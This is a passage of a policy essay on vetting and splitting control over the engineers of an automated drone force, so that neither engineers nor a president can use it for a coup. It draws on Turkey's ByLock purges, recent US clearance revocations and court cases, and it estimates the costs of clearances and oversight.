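Companies have a weaker claim than individuals when they restrict lawful uses. The state can reject their terms and buy elsewhere, and Judge Lin noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to do so. Penalties beyond that may make other suppliers and their engineers less willing to object when an order is unlawful.

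## Deciding who runs the vetting, and whether it can replace coup-proofing

A leader who controls the vetting office can keep out both engineers who might plot against the state and engineers who would refuse to help him. In most countries the vetting office answers to the executive, as DCSA does in the United States.

Suppose, as before, that a dangerous act in the imaginary force needs one approval from each of two groups of five administrators. Engineers who want to overthrow the government need a plotter in each group. A president attempting a self-coup only needs one person in each group who will obey an unlawful order. Obeying is easier than plotting, so say that 30% would do it. Then the president's appointees take over the vetting and choose people for personal loyalty, which cuts the share of plotters from 1% to 0.1% and raises the share who would obey to 60%:

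| Who chooses the administrators | Chance that engineers can stage their own plot | Chance that a president finds the approvals he needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vetting | 0.24% | 69% |
| Vetting for loyalty to the president | 0.0025% | 98% |

The 30% and 60% are invented, but any screen for personal loyalty would push the two risks in opposite directions. A government that worried only about plots by its engineers would rate the new vetting about a hundred times better. Coup-proofing has always had a similar focus on threats to the ruler. The rulers in Quinlivan's study were protecting themselves, and none of their methods would have stopped a ruler from abolishing a parliament.

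### Turkey after July 2016

On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. About 250 people died, and jets bombed the parliament. The government blamed the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States and once allied with the ruling party. Gülen denied ordering the coup.

To find his followers, the authorities relied heavily on ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that they said the movement had built for its members. The intelligence service used data from the app's servers to identify about 100,000 users. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch, Turkish courts treated use of ByLock as enough on its own to convict someone of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation. Statewatch counts more than 90,000 people, including police officers and judges, whom the state dismissed or arrested over the app.

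In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that 11,480 phone numbers had been linked to ByLock by mistake, or about one for every nine identified users. Their owners had installed ordinary programs, such as music players and a compass showing the direction of prayer, which connected to ByLock's servers without their knowledge. Prosecutors said programmers in the movement had arranged this to hide the real users among them. If so, a few engineers had corrupted the state's main test of loyalty.

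The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the test in September 2023, in the case of a teacher, Yüksel Yalçınkaya. *‘Article 7’ Shockwaves, ByLock and Beyond* (Turkut, 2023) recounts that an emergency decree dismissed him from public service and a court then convicted him. The judges accepted that using ByLock could suggest some link with the movement. But they found by 16 votes to 1 that his trial had been unfair, partly because the Turkish courts never let him have the raw data independently examined. They also found, by 11 to 6, that the courts had stretched the crime beyond what the law said (European Court of Human Rights, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for terrorism offences*, 2023). About 8,500 similar applications were pending before the court. Turkey's justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, replied that the court should not have re-examined evidence that Turkish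 judges at every level had found sufficient (Euronews, 2023).

Turkey set up a commission to review dismissals. The government and a judicial council under its influence chose the members. The commission received about 127,000 applications and accepted about 18,000, but took more than five years.

An earlier Turkish case is more worrying for anyone who plans to vet engineers. In 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers of planning a coup known as Sledgehammer. The main evidence was a set of computer files dated 2003, but some of them used features of office software that Microsoft released in 2007. Courts later threw out the convictions, and many Turks, including Erdoğan's government, came to blame police and prosecutors loyal to Gülen for the case. Officers close to Gülen's movement had meanwhile filled some of the vacant posts, and analysts think some of them joined the 2016 coup attempt,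 so the Sledgehammer prosecutions probably made a real plot easier.

Vetting and monitoring engineers would also depend on digital records kept by coworkers of the people under suspicion. An administrator who could alter a log could make an honest colleague look like a saboteur.

### Clearances and loyalty in the United States since 2025

In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to withdraw the security clearances of people including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, saying that their access was "no longer in the national interest". He had earlier pointed out that Biden stopped Trump's intelligence briefings in 2021. In August 2025 the government withdrew clearances from 37 more current and former officials. Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, accused them of leaking intelligence or distorting it for political ends. *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll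 sue Trump administration* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that some had worked on the finding that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help Trump. A year later Frank Kendall, who ran the Air Force under Biden, lost his clearance. Officials said he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave to Trump. Kendall denies this and says the administration habitually punishes its critics by withdrawing their clearances.

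Most of these people had left government, so revoking their clearances changed little about who runs its systems. But the 37 included Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's chief data scientist and one of the government's leading experts on AI. The New York Times reported that the agency's acting director had asked Gabbard what the evidence against him was. If a leader can remove a scientist like Nguyen without convincing the head of the scientist's agency, he could also remove an administrator of a drone fleet.

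Officials have also used polygraphs. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's chief of staff ordered a leak investigation and said it would include them. That October The Washington Post reported a draft plan for random polygraph tests and secrecy agreements covering more than 5,000 people in the Pentagon's top offices. The Pentagon's spokesman called the report untrue. Critics said such tests would frighten staff into personal loyalty and catch few spies. According to The New York Times, FBI examiners asked some senior staff whether they had said anything negative about the director, Kash Patel, a question that tests personal loyalty whatever its purpose.

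In February 2026 the FBI dismissed nine people who had worked on the investigation into classified documents at Trump's Florida home. IBTimes UK's *Nine FBI Employees Say They Were Fired for Doing Their Jobs* reports FBI Director Kash Patel's position that dismissals follow internal investigations that find misconduct. The nine say they had no investigation, notice or hearing. CBS News' *9 fired FBI employees who worked on Trump documents case sue* describes their lawsuit, which claims that an agent on a team supporting Patel asked for urgent access to the case files just before the dismissals. No court has tested these claims yet. A leader could similarly use an automated force's records of refusals to choose whom to dismiss.

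### What an engineer could appeal

If a contractor's engineer challenges the loss of her clearance, both the judge who hears her case and the members of the appeal board work for the Defense Department. Under a 1960 presidential order, a department head can also personally revoke her access without a hearing if he decides that a hearing would endanger national security. She cannot appeal that decision within the executive branch.

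The courts offer less help than one might expect. The Navy refused a clearance to Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base in Bremerton, Washington, because of his criminal record, and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to three that the board could check whether the Navy had followed its own procedure, but not whether it had been right to refuse the clearance. Justice Blackmun, writing for the majority, reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how somebody will behave, which outsiders without the expertise cannot judge. Justice White argued in dissent that existing law already protected secrets without denying employees a hearing on the reasons for their dismissal.

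Lower courts have extended the rule to claims under the Constitution. The FBI revoked Jason Lee's clearance after he failed three polygraph tests, then dismissed him. Lee said the FBI had acted because of his race, his national origin and things he had said. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), Judge Katsas wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that Egan barred courts from considering these claims. An engineer could therefore lose her career for failing a polygraph, a test whose accuracy scientists doubt, without a judge reviewing the result.

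Courts can still examine how the government reached its decision. Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, was on Trump's March 2025 list, and the government admitted that it had skipped the usual process when it revoked his clearance. In December 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the government to restore it. He wrote in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that Zaid was challenging the lack of any individual assessment, which courts could review. Four other judges blocked similar orders against law firms.

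The government appealed. At a hearing in May 2026, its lawyer, Abhishek Kambli, said that courts could not intervene even if a president revoked clearances by race, or revoked those of every lawyer who represented the other party. He said the remedies were impeachment, elections and new laws (Law&Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*). *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026) reports that he took the same view of a president who revoked a clearance because its holder would not pay a $1 million bribe. Judge Neomi Rao made the best point for his side. She said everyone agrees that a president may refuse clearances to supporters of Hezbollah, and that a court cannot say which groups are dangerous and which are merely partisan. The judges did not say when they would rule.

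Even if Zaid wins, the ruling would give engineers little protection. It would stop a president who announces a list of names, but a more careful one could tell the vetting office to open a separate file on each engineer and reach the same result, and courts would probably not examine the reasons behind those decisions. A clearance can also be used against a whole company. Mondaq's *Security-Clearance Decisions And Employment Claims In The Space And Defense Sectors* notes that a firm may lose the right to do secret work if one of its officers loses a clearance. The head of a drone contractor who objected to an order could therefore put the company's secret work at risk.

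Procedural rules can still slow a purge. In July 2026 another federal appeals court ruled that the CIA and the office of the director of national intelligence must give officers dismissed over diversity work a chance to appeal or find another post, as the agencies' own regulations require. The judges wrote that these rights apply "also when termination is directed from the top" (Law&Crime's *4th Circuit lectures DOJ while ruling in favor of CIA agents*). The government has asked the full court to reconsider.

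Overseers could track what prompts each revocation and look for signs that vetting has been captured. In a sound system, nearly every revocation begins with a record or a report, such as an arrest or a colleague's complaint. If many begin with a name sent down from a minister's office, somebody is using vetting as a pretext to remove people.

### Coup-proofing methods and their equivalents

| Method used on officers | Nearest equivalent for engineers | What carries over | What does not, and why |
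|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal appointments | Clearances, and the choice of administrators and key holders | So few posts matter that a ruler could fill them all with people he trusts | He cannot hire only relatives, because few of them have the skills |
| Rotation | Moving administrators between systems; random reviewers and shifts | It breaks up private arrangements between colleagues | Engineers need months to learn a system, and a backdoor keeps working after its author moves |
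| Purges | Revoking clearances and access rights | It takes minutes | The dismissed engineer's code stays on the drones, and a replacement takes most of a year |
| Surveillance | Continuous vetting, activity monitoring and logs | Machines record acts that an officer could have hidden | Tiny plots have few members who might inform, and a skilled insider may forge the records |
| Rival forces | A second group of approvers, keys held by other branches, several suppliers | Neither side can act alone | A key holder can refuse but cannot fight, and two fleets that run the same software are not rivals |

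Of the usual coup-proofing methods, purges transfer least well to engineers. A colonel who is dismissed loses command of his regiment, but an engineer may leave behind an instruction in the software that nobody has found. A force that dismisses an engineer for disloyalty should therefore review everything she wrote or approved, starting with the files that determine whose orders the drones follow.

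Of the coup-proofing methods, rival forces carry over best to engineers, because requiring a second group's approval costs far less than keeping a second army and weakens the force less in battle. A ruler who used rival forces always had to fear, as Asad did in 1984, that one of them would turn on him, but engineers who can only withhold a signature cannot seize the capital.

So the measures can probably replace coup-proofing against plots by engineers, and may work better. They offer no protection against a self-coup if the leader appoints both groups of approvers, chooses who vets them and can read the logs first. To guard against that, a state has to put some of these powers outside the leader's control.

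### Spreading control

An independent vetting body could decide clearances for the 25 or so people with dangerous powers. Parliament, the courts and the government might each appoint a third of its members, for single terms longer than a president's. Britain's appeal panel and a Canadian agency that hears complaints about clearances can only make recommendations, but this body would need the power to overrule the government. It would also need its own investigators, because if it only read summaries from the intelligence service, it could make the same mistake as the Turkish courts.

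The force would still need to suspend a suspect at once, and a president could abuse that by suspending likely refusers the day before a coup. A suspension should therefore remove the suspect's power to sign without giving it to anyone else. If the drones need three signatures out of five and the president suspends two holders, all three of the others must agree, so he would gain only if he could name the replacements.

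A legislature could receive the full list of people with dangerous powers and every change to it, with the reason for the change. American presidents have to report covert operations to Congress's intelligence committees or, in extraordinary cases, to eight congressional leaders. A committee controlled by the president's party may not look closely, so its opposition members should be able to demand the records on their own. Congress could also pass a law allowing courts to review clearance decisions. The Egan opinion allowed for such a law, and Kambli named new laws as one of the remedies. A 2014 law forbids agencies to revoke a clearance as punishment for a protected report, but it relies on inspectors general, whom a president can dismiss.

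Control of the force could be split between branches of government. Forethought recommends that no one person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that orders either pass through several officials or need approval from several, possibly with a judicial veto. In the imaginary force, a parliamentary office could employ and vet the second group of administrators, which would keep the share who would obey an unlawful order at 30%. The number of approvals required from this outside group matters more than having the group at all. If one is enough, a president who has filled the first group with loyalists still succeeds 82% of the time, because he needs only one willing person out of five. If three of the five must approve, his chance falls to 16%.

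Outsiders already hold keys of this kind for the internet. The system that turns web addresses into numbers depends on a master signing key. ICANN, which runs the system, can use the key only when at least three of a site's seven outside volunteers take part. They normally meet about four times a year. The arrangement works, but it has had problems. In February 2020 a meeting was delayed because a safe would not open, and during the pandemic several volunteers posted their physical keys to staff instead of travelling.

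Courts could keep their own copy of the logs, which the machines would send to them directly. A court should not depend on an agency's description of its own work. In 2009, the court that supervises foreign intelligence surveillance in the United States learned that since 2006 the NSA had been checking Americans' phone records every day against a list of about 17,800 numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the standard the court had set. Nobody at the agency had told the judges, who had been renewing the programme every few months. Courts would also need a few engineers of their own to read the logs.

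### Secrecy, delay and deadlock

Each outside office adds people who know secrets. If ten outsiders could read everything that the 25 engineers can, the chance that at least one of the 35 is disloyal would be 30%, up from 22%. Most outsiders need much less access. For example, a court can check whether and when the list of commanders changed, and who approved the change, without seeing where any drone is.

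Delay is a harder objection, since an enemy might kill several commanders in one night and parliament might be unable to meet. The branches could agree on successors in advance, as many states do for their heads of government, and store the names on the drones. New radio frequencies and navigation fixes should not need an outside signature.

Deadlock is the most serious of the three. A parliament in a budget dispute could refuse to sign anything until the president gave way, much as Congress has let the US government shut down. The safest rule for the list of commanders is to keep the old one in force until enough key holders agree on a new one. That could leave a general the president has dismissed in command of drones. But if a president could remove names on his own, he could remove everyone except one friend. A reasonable compromise is to let him suspend a commander immediately, with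 command passing to a deputy the branches have already approved.

Some constitutions may not allow these designs. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give the power to carry out the law to an official it can remove, so a key held by an office of Congress would probably face a legal challenge. A parliamentary system could more easily give its legislature a key, but the prime minister usually leads the majority, so some of the required signatures would have to come from the opposition.

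A determined leader could also try to abolish all of these safeguards. Forethought concedes that a leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but argues that he would face resistance from others who benefit from them, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy chance came along. That seems right for a leader who is tempted by a coup but not committed to one. Against a committed leader, the keys help most if the drones themselves check the signatures. He would then have to persuade the other key holders or replace the software on 2,000 machines without their approval, and either would take time and attract attention.

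## What the controls cost

These controls cost a government money, make it wait for engineers, deprive it of people it would have liked to hire or keep, and leave it with fewer drones ready to fly. The spending is the easiest of these to count, but for a force of 200 engineers, the wait for clearances probably costs far more than the clearances themselves.

### A vetting system years behind schedule

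After hackers stole millions of background files in 2015, the US president told the Pentagon to build new computer systems for vetting. The Pentagon began work on these systems, called the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. The GAO official Czyz (2026) told a House subcommittee in *Personnel Vetting* that the Pentagon had spent $2.4 billion on NBIS and on keeping the old systems running through fiscal year 2024, and that it expects to spend another $2.2 billion by 2031.

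GAO blames poor planning for much of the delay. It examined the project's schedule in 2021 and 2023 and found it unreliable both times. DCSA took over the project in October 2020 and promised the first full set of features by the end of fiscal year 2023. It missed that date and stopped work in early 2024 to reconsider its approach. It is now modernising the code of the old systems instead of building everything from scratch. The new target is the end of fiscal year 2027.

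Czyz doubts that date too, because the managers have not worked out which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late. The managers replied that such a list would misrepresent the way they work. Justin Overbaugh, then DCSA's acting director, gave Congress a different explanation. ClearanceJobs reported that he said the agency had suffered an identity crisis since it was formed from separate organisations, and that earlier leaders had cared too much about branding.

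Spread over 15 years, the $4.6 billion comes to about $77 a year for each of the roughly four million people DCSA serves. A small country that built its own system would spread the cost over far fewer people. The delay has also held up a planned feature that would decide simple cases automatically and free officials for difficult ones.

### The price of a background check

DCSA sells its investigations to other agencies at published prices. DCSA (2025) set the price of a Top Secret investigation at $5,890 for the year that began on 1 October 2026. The Defense Department pays $6,240, which includes the decision on the clearance. Inquiries abroad add $990. Continuous vetting costs the department $94.80 a year per person, including follow-up on alerts.

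Continuous vetting is much cheaper than the reinvestigations it replaced. A Top Secret reinvestigation, including the decision, costs the department $3,580. At one every six years, that is about $600 a year per engineer, so the imaginary force saves about $500 a year on each of its 200 engineers, or $100,000 in total.

Agencies report savings, though without figures. In a GAO survey of 45 federal agencies, at least 31 credited continuous vetting and related record checks with lower risk, lower costs, greater efficiency or other benefits. But 41 said finding the resources for the wider vetting reform had been at least somewhat hard.

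Contractors were less positive about the reform. About 45% told GAO that it had not changed their ability to manage risk when hiring, while 22% said their ability had improved. Half had needed more training and 14% had needed more staff. Because the government pays for the investigations, contractors bear some of the reform's costs but see few of the savings. Fewer than half of the contractors GAO approached replied, and they answered in 2024, before DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations.

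### How long a clearance takes

Top Secret clearances took longer and longer between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. By early 2025 agencies needed 206 days on average, against a goal of 114, even with the slowest tenth of cases left out. Figures from the Performance Accountability Council show a peak that summer and then a sharp fall:

| Period | Average days for high-risk cases, which include Top Secret (slowest tenth left out) |
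|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 183 |
| January to March 2025 | 206 |
| July to September 2025 | 220 |
| October to December 2025 | 205 |
| January to March 2026 | 148 |

The goal is now 75 days. Most of the improvement came from faster investigations, and it may not last. According to the Performance Accountability Council, DCSA's unfinished cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the following summer, partly because continuous vetting produced so many alerts to follow up.

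The official figures also disagree with one another. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) for January to March reported that Top Secret investigations had fallen to 57 days by the end of the quarter, but the next edition gave 90 days for the same quarter. Many of the errors GAO found in earlier figures arose because DCSA left out the slowest cases separately at each stage. For one agency, GAO corrected the average for the paperwork stage from 28 days to 36.

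A Top Secret clearance takes 243 days, according to figures that DCSA gave the industry's advisory committee and ClearanceJobs reported. That figure counts every case, as new rules require, so it is not comparable with older figures, which leave out the slow cases. The investigation takes 97 days and the decision on the file takes 126, so hiring more investigators would do little about the longest part of the wait.

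About 80% of workers start on a preliminary decision, before their final clearance. That decision took 24 days on average for high-risk posts in the spring of 2026. But in a force that gives nobody dangerous rights before final clearance, a new administrator can do only part of the job for eight months.

### People the state drives away

A vetting system can do more harm by rejecting a loyal expert than by missing a disloyal one. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. In 1950 the government withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had been a Communist, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then restricted his movements for five years.

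In 1955 the United States let Qian Xuesen return to China, at about the time China released captured American airmen. He later led the Chinese missile programme. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had known him, called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

China would probably have built missiles without Qian, since the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and instructors in the late 1950s. Losing his clearance was also only the first of his troubles, and he might have stayed if the U.S. government had not tried to deport him. Even so, a record check that flags 89 innocent engineers for every saboteur will sometimes flag a person like Qian, and how the state treats that person may matter more than the flag itself.

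Since 2022, Russia has arrested three senior scientists at an institute in Novosibirsk that studies hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound). Courts sentenced Anatoly Maslov to 14 years for treason in May 2024 and Alexander Shiplyuk, the institute's director, to 15 years that September. Both men said they were innocent. Their colleagues wrote in a 2023 open letter that the institute had checked the men's papers and talks for secrets and found none.

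The letter also said that the best students were refusing to join the institute and that young staff were leaving science. The courts heard the cases in secret, so outsiders cannot judge the evidence. Nobody has shown that the arrests slowed Russia's weapons programmes, and the missiles it fires at Ukraine were designed before the arrests. If the letter is right, the damage will appear years from now, when Russia lacks people to design new weapons.

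Citizenship rules keep out people who have done nothing to attract suspicion. The think tank MacroPolo studied the researchers who wrote the best papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those working in the United States, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A citizenship rule would hurt a drone force less than these percentages suggest, because many of the researchers who studied abroad have since become citizens and the force does not need the world's best researchers. Still, the force would have to choose from a much smaller group than a technology company can.

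The wait shrinks that group further. The Performance Accountability Council admits that many qualified candidates have given up on government work to avoid the vetting, but it gives no number. If a citizenship rule excluded 40 of every 100 suitable engineers and half of the rest would not wait eight months, the force could hire from only 30, while competing employers could hire from all 100.

### Drones without engineers

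If 15% of the imaginary force's engineers left each year and each replacement waited 243 days for full clearance, about 20 of the 200 posts would lack a fully cleared engineer at any time. About 15 of those would be maintainers' posts. Each maintainer looks after 13 drones, so about 200 drones, a tenth of the fleet, would have no regular maintainer. The other 135 maintainers could cover them by looking after about 15 drones each, as long as nothing else went wrong.

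Delays to software also affect readiness. If a new radio link stays useful for six weeks before an enemy learns to jam it, a three-day review uses up 7% of its useful life, and a month's wait more than two thirds. So only changes to the dangerous parts of the software should wait a month.

Armed forces often publish how many of their aircraft can fly, but rarely how many are grounded because someone is waiting for a clearance. Without such figures, nobody can compare the readiness lost to these controls with the damage done by older coup-proofing, such as when Syria held its best tanks back from the first assault in 1973.

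### A yearly budget

The budget below assumes that each staff member costs $215,000 a year. Jones estimated this figure in *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs* by adding benefits to the average wage of information security analysts around Washington. Those analysts include people without clearances, who may earn less. At that rate, the 200 engineers cost $43 million a year.

Thirty replacements a year each need a Top Secret clearance and draw pay for 243 days before they have full rights. Two-person control adds five administrators, because keeping one from each of two groups on duty at all hours takes ten people instead of five. The force also needs 7.75 code reviewers and two investigators, one for the nine yearly alerts from record checks and one for the 50 or so false alarms from software that watches behaviour.

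In the last column, the full regime applies only to the ten administrators and the 40 engineers who write code. The other 150 get a $735 Secret-level check and start work after a preliminary decision, which takes about 11 days.

| Yearly cost | All 200 engineers | Administrators and programmers only |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks | $0.19 million | $0.06 million |
| Continuous vetting | $0.02 million | $0.02 million |
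| Pay during the wait | $4.29 million | $1.22 million |
| Second group of administrators | $1.08 million | $1.08 million |
| Code reviewers | $1.67 million | $1.67 million |
| Alert investigators | $0.43 million | $0.27 million |
| Total | $7.7 million | $4.3 million |

Pay during the wait makes up more than half of the first total. New engineers can do some work without dangerous rights, so the table overstates this cost by treating their time as worthless. If they do half their normal work while they wait, the total for all 200 falls to $5.5 million, and the wait is still the largest item.

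An idle engineer costs $589 a day, and DCSA charges $499 extra for priority handling of a Top Secret case. Priority handling would therefore pay for itself if it shortened the wait by one day, but the price list does not specify how much time it saves.

Hiring people who already hold a clearance would save much more, because transferring a clearance within the Pentagon takes about two days. If ten of the 30 replacements already had one, the force would save about $1.4 million a year. But contractors cannot build up a reserve of cleared engineers, because American rules, as quoted by Jones, forbid a "cache of cleared employees".

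The narrower regime is 44% cheaper, but nearly two thirds of that saving would disappear if the other 150 engineers had to wait about six months for a final Secret clearance before starting work.

Limiting full checks to administrators would leave out 15 of the 25 people on the inventory of dangerous powers. Including them would add about $340,000 a year and bring the total to $4.6 million, which seems well worth it.

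### What an insider costs

The usual figures for the damage insiders do come from the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. Its 2025 study, which the security company DTEX paid for, estimated that insiders cost the average organisation surveyed $17.4 million a year. A malicious incident cost about $715,000. At that rate, the $4.6 million regime would have to prevent six or seven malicious incidents a year to cover its cost, far more than a force of 200 engineers is likely to have.

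This is weak evidence. DTEX sells software for catching insiders, and the companies estimated their own losses. The total includes what they spent on monitoring, so it counts some of the cost of controls as a cost of incidents. More than half of the incidents were careless mistakes. None was a coup, and an average from ordinary businesses can't be used to estimate the cost of one.

The economist Erik Meyersson estimated that successful coups against democratic governments lowered growth in income per person by a percentage point or more a year over the following decade. In a country that produces $500 billion a year, one point is $5 billion in the first year alone. Counting only that first-year loss, the $4.6 million control regime is worth its price if it cuts the yearly chance of a successful coup by about 0.09 percentage points. Nobody could measure so small a change, and even after 50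 years without a coup, nobody could tell whether the controls had helped prevent one.

Extending the full regime to the remaining 135 engineers would cost another $3 million a year. Most of them are maintainers, and if the machines reject unsigned software, each could do little more than ground a few drones. The same money would pay for 14 more code reviewers, who would probably do more to keep a backdoor out of the whole fleet.
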